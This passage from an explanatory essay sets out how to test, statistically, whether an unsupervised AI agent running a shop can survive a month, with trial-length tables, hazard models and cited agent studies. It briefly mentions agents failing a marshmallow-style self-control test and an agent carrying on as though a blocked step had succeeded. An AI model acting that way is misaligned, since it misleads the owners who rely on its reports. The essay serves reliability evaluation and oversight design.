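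For the shop, 3/H must be at most 0.00066, so H must be at least about 4,550 hours. This is 28.4 four-week runs, or 29 when rounded up. The table gives the trial lengths for other targets (own calculations).

| Chance of surviving 160 hours | Clean hours needed | Clean four-week runs needed | Time if the runs follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 | 5 | 20 weeks |
| 80% | 2,150 | 14 | 1.1 years |
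| 90% | 4,550 | 29 | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 9,340 | 59 | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 47,700 | 299 | 23 years |

None of the real shops described earlier comes close to 29 clean months. At the Half-Life Tax calculator's default prices, the agent's work alone would cost about $82,000 for 29 runs and $842,000 for 299 (own calculations).

A tester who applies the rule to several kinds of failure should not add the resulting limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them gives a more pessimistic result than intended. Suppose a trial of 4,550 hours contains no insolvency, no stall and no irreversible harm. Adding three separate limits of 3/4,550 gives a survival probability of only 73%. But the trial contained no terminal failure of any kind, so a single limit of 3/4,550 covers all three, and the survival probability is still 90% (own calculations).

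### When the agent fails during the trial

One failure raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/H to 4.7/H, and a second raises it to 6.3/H. The next table shows how many runs the trial then needs (own calculations).

| Terminal failures in the trial | Runs needed to show 90% survival | Runs needed to show 99% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

If one of the 29 runs fails, the trial supports a survival probability of only about 85%. A trial planned with 46 runs can allow one failure, but adding 17 runs after a failure, and passing the agent if they are all clean, gives it a second chance to pass by luck. An agent that survives exactly 90% of months would then pass 7% of the time instead of 5% (own calculations). The owner should therefore fix the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before the trial starts.

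A trial that allows one failure from the outset rejects fewer good agents than a trial that allows none. An agent that survives 99% of months has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 runs, but only an 8% chance of failing more than once in 46 runs (own calculations).

### Why short runs can't stand in for long ones

If the hazard is constant, 4,550 one-hour runs provide the same evidence as 29 four-week runs, and the owner could finish them in a day by running many agents at once. But short runs can give a badly wrong answer if the hazard changes over time. The three agents in the table each have a 50% chance of surviving 160 hours. The table shows what a tester would conclude about them from plenty of runs of the stated length by assuming a constant hazard (own calculations, using Weibull curves).

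| Length of each run | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Rising hazard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| 40 hours | 30% | 50% | 84% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rising hazard in the last column is the most dangerous case. A shop's hazard can rise because its cash reserve drains, because promises made to customers in the first week fall due in the fourth, or because the agent's notes slowly fill with errors. Every short run starts with a full reserve and empty notes, so it ends before these problems can close the shop. The agent with the rising hazard would have a 37% chance of completing 4,550 hours of eight-hour runs without a failure (own calculation). If it did, its owner would then leave it in charge for a month, though it would have only an even chance of lasting that long.

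Short runs make the agent with the falling hazard look much worse than it is, because its hazard is highest at the start. A setup mistake, such as a wrong password, would produce this pattern.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival methods to agents and found such differences. They adapted the marshmallow test of self-control, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent had to say whether it would wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating counted as a failure, and a run that reached the end without a failure was censored. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models, all small or fairly old.

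About 6.2% of the agents ate at the first step, but 82.4% waited until the end. A tester who saw only the first step and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted that 28% would wait (own calculation). The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of high risk late in the run.

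Some of the fall after the first step probably comes from a mixture of agents. The researchers told some of them to act as children, which multiplied the odds of eating at any step by 8.65 compared with acting as adults, so the most impatient agents would have eaten early and dropped out. The rules also allowed agents to eat whenever they liked, so eating is a much milder failure than closing a shop. Bogdanov and colleagues don't claim that the test predicts how agents behave in real use, but it does show that one model's hazard curve can't be assumed to hold for another.

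Full-length runs avoid the problem. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving a month would survive 29 separate month-long runs with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, however its hazard changes within the month. The trial still would not measure survival in a second month that starts with problems left over from the first.

### Defining failure and recording interventions

The owner should write down what counts as a terminal failure before the first run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such rules, written for an AI judge that reads records of long agent sessions. The judge must describe what the agent did, not what it supposedly thought, and must not treat missing log entries as failures. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, reporting that is not a failure, but carrying on as though the step had succeeded is.

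These rules are sensible for finding an agent's faults, but the rule on permissions doesn't suit an unsupervised shop. If the agent reports a locked account and nobody reads the report, the shop stalls. The owner should count the stall as a terminal failure even though the agent did nothing wrong.

The trial needs a rule for counting interventions, because people will step in when real money is involved. Suppose that of 20 runs, 14 last the full 160 hours, two end in a terminal failure and four end when a person steps in. The six shorter runs last 80 hours on average, so the trial contains 2,720 hours. Counting the interventions as failures gives a rate of 6/2,720 per hour, or a 70% chance of surviving four weeks. Treating them as censored gives 2/2,720 per hour, or an 89% chance (own calculations).

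The first figure is too pessimistic if the agent would have solved some of the problems by itself. The second is usually too optimistic, because censoring assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone as well as the rest, and people step in when a run is going badly. Censoring is fair only when the reason for stepping in had nothing to do with the agent's work, such as a power cut. The worst choice is to let a run continue after the correction and record it as clean. An owner should report both figures and base the decision on the lower one. Routine help that the finished business will also have, such as a worker who restocks shelves, doesn't count as an intervention.

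### Plotting the results

The Kaplan–Meier method turns such records into a survival curve without assuming a constant hazard or any other shape. Each time a run fails, the tester multiplies the survival estimate by the share of runs in progress that did not fail at that time. Censored runs count as in progress until they stop.

Suppose one of ten runs fails at hour 30, a person stops another at hour 60, a third fails at hour 90 and the other seven finish. The estimated probability of survival falls to 9/10 at hour 30 and doesn't change at hour 60. At hour 90, eight runs are in progress and seven survive, so the estimate becomes 9/10 × 7/8, or 79%. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the estimate follows a roughly straight line if the hazard is constant. A line that steepens towards the end suggests late failures that short runs miss.

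Greenwood's formula, the usual choice for calculating intervals around a survival estimate, can be unreliable in a small trial. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which describes another version of the marshmallow test, uses it to calculate 95% intervals. For the ten runs above, the formula gives an interval from 52% to 105%, although survival cannot exceed 100%. If no run fails, the interval has no width, as if survival were certain (own calculations). A tester with few or no failures should use the rule of three instead.

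### Repeating scenarios and varying conditions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that most benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment, which doesn't show an owner whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or after someone rewords the request or a database changes its format. The Princeton researchers repeated each task and reworded the instructions, as described earlier, and also changed the format of the tools and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

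Most of the 15 models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, though the newest models generally handled it somewhat better. A shop's trial should therefore include customers who ask for the same thing in different ways.

The study's tasks are short, so its methods show how to vary a trial but not how long to make it. Repeating a scenario helps to separate random failures from missing skills, but it adds little evidence about new scenarios. If two runs of a scenario always had the same result, 15 scenarios run twice would count as only 15 months, enough to show 82% survival instead of 90% (own calculation). A stress test in which a shop's tools fail 20% of the time is probably harsher than a real shop. The 29 runs that count towards the target should therefore be a random sample of ordinary months, and the repeats and stress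 tests should be extra.

It makes sense to run short tests first, because a week of them will expose an agent with a high early hazard before the owner pays for a full month. The owner can also start short runs from a copy of a three-week-old shop, with its debts, open complaints and untidy notes. But runs from the same copy share its history, so the owner needs copies of many different shops, and producing those takes nearly as long as the full-length runs would.

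### Restarting the count

Each time the owner changes the model or the prompt, the trial is testing a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about repairs to ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without a failure. The effect of rewording on agents suggests that even a small edit to a prompt carries the same risk.

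Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, but this took a 12-fold increase in total testing time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

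A slow trial is almost useless because replacing the model restarts the count. Completing 29 consecutive runs takes 2.2 years, and few owners would keep the old model for that long. METR's time horizon would double about seven times in that period at its recent pace of once every 3.6 months (own calculation). Running 29 shops at once would take only four weeks, but they would provide less evidence than 29 independent months because their failures can share causes.

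### The limits that safety engineers found

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to a far stricter target. They considered aircraft software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that nobody can establish such a low failure rate by testing.

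A shop needs far less than that. Butler and Finelli call a system moderately reliable if it fails between once in a thousand hours and once in 10 million. The shop's 90% target, about one failure in 1,500 hours, and its 99% target, one in 16,000, both fall in this range (own calculations), so the obstacles to testing them are mostly money and time. But Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate, and they say in a footnote that a changing one requires even more testing, because the tester has to examine the system at every stage of its mission.

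### Prior evidence

An owner rarely starts a trial knowing nothing about the agent. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new data, to calculate how much such knowledge is worth. Under a constant hazard, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the owner's belief before the trial. For an owner with no prior knowledge, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), so an agent that has run for a month without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another month. A 90% chance takes 1,440 clean hours, or nine runs (own calculation).

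The Bayesian formula gives nine, far fewer than 29, because it averages over all the failure rates that could have produced the clean record. That is enough for someone betting on the next month. The rule of three gives the larger number because it guards against the possibility that the failure rate is high and the agent was lucky.

With a equal to 1, prior knowledge counts as b extra hours of running without failure. An owner whose earlier experience is worth 720 hours needs only 720 more (own calculation). The value of b is hard to justify. Good results from another shop count only to the extent that the two shops and their agents are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses that find accidents extremely improbable often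 turn out to be wrong.

Simulation is a faster way to gather evidence, because an agent can get through many simulated months in a few days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. But we then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges the results. If the simulated customers never lie about a refund, a thousand months without a failure won't show how the agent deals with a customer who does.

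### Staged exposure and limited losses

An owner can also begin real operation during the trial and lengthen the unsupervised stretches as the clean record grows. Littlewood and Strigini mention the possibility of setting less strict requirements at the start of a system's life, as long as people openly accept the extra risk. Under the formula for an owner without prior knowledge, the chance of failure in each stretch stays at 10% if the stretch is one-ninth as long as the clean record so far. After 360 clean hours, the owner can leave the agent unsupervised for a 40-hour week, and after 1,440, for four such weeks (own calculations).

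The risk in each stretch is small, but it accumulates over many stretches. An agent that has run for 360 hours without a failure has only a 25% chance of reaching 1,440 hours without one (own calculation). Supervised hours count only if nobody had to step in, and a failure that takes a month to develop won't appear until the agent has run unsupervised for a month.

Limiting the damage from failures is the most practical answer. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear power guidelines, which forbid designers to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more safety than that must have a separate protection system.

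For a shop, the separate system could be a bank account with little money in it and a payment limit that the agent can't change. If the worst outcome is the loss of $2,000 and a month's trade, the owner might accept an 80% chance of survival, which takes 14 clean runs to show instead of 29. The limit is a fixed rule that either blocks a payment or doesn't, so the owner can test it with 299 forbidden payments in an afternoon.
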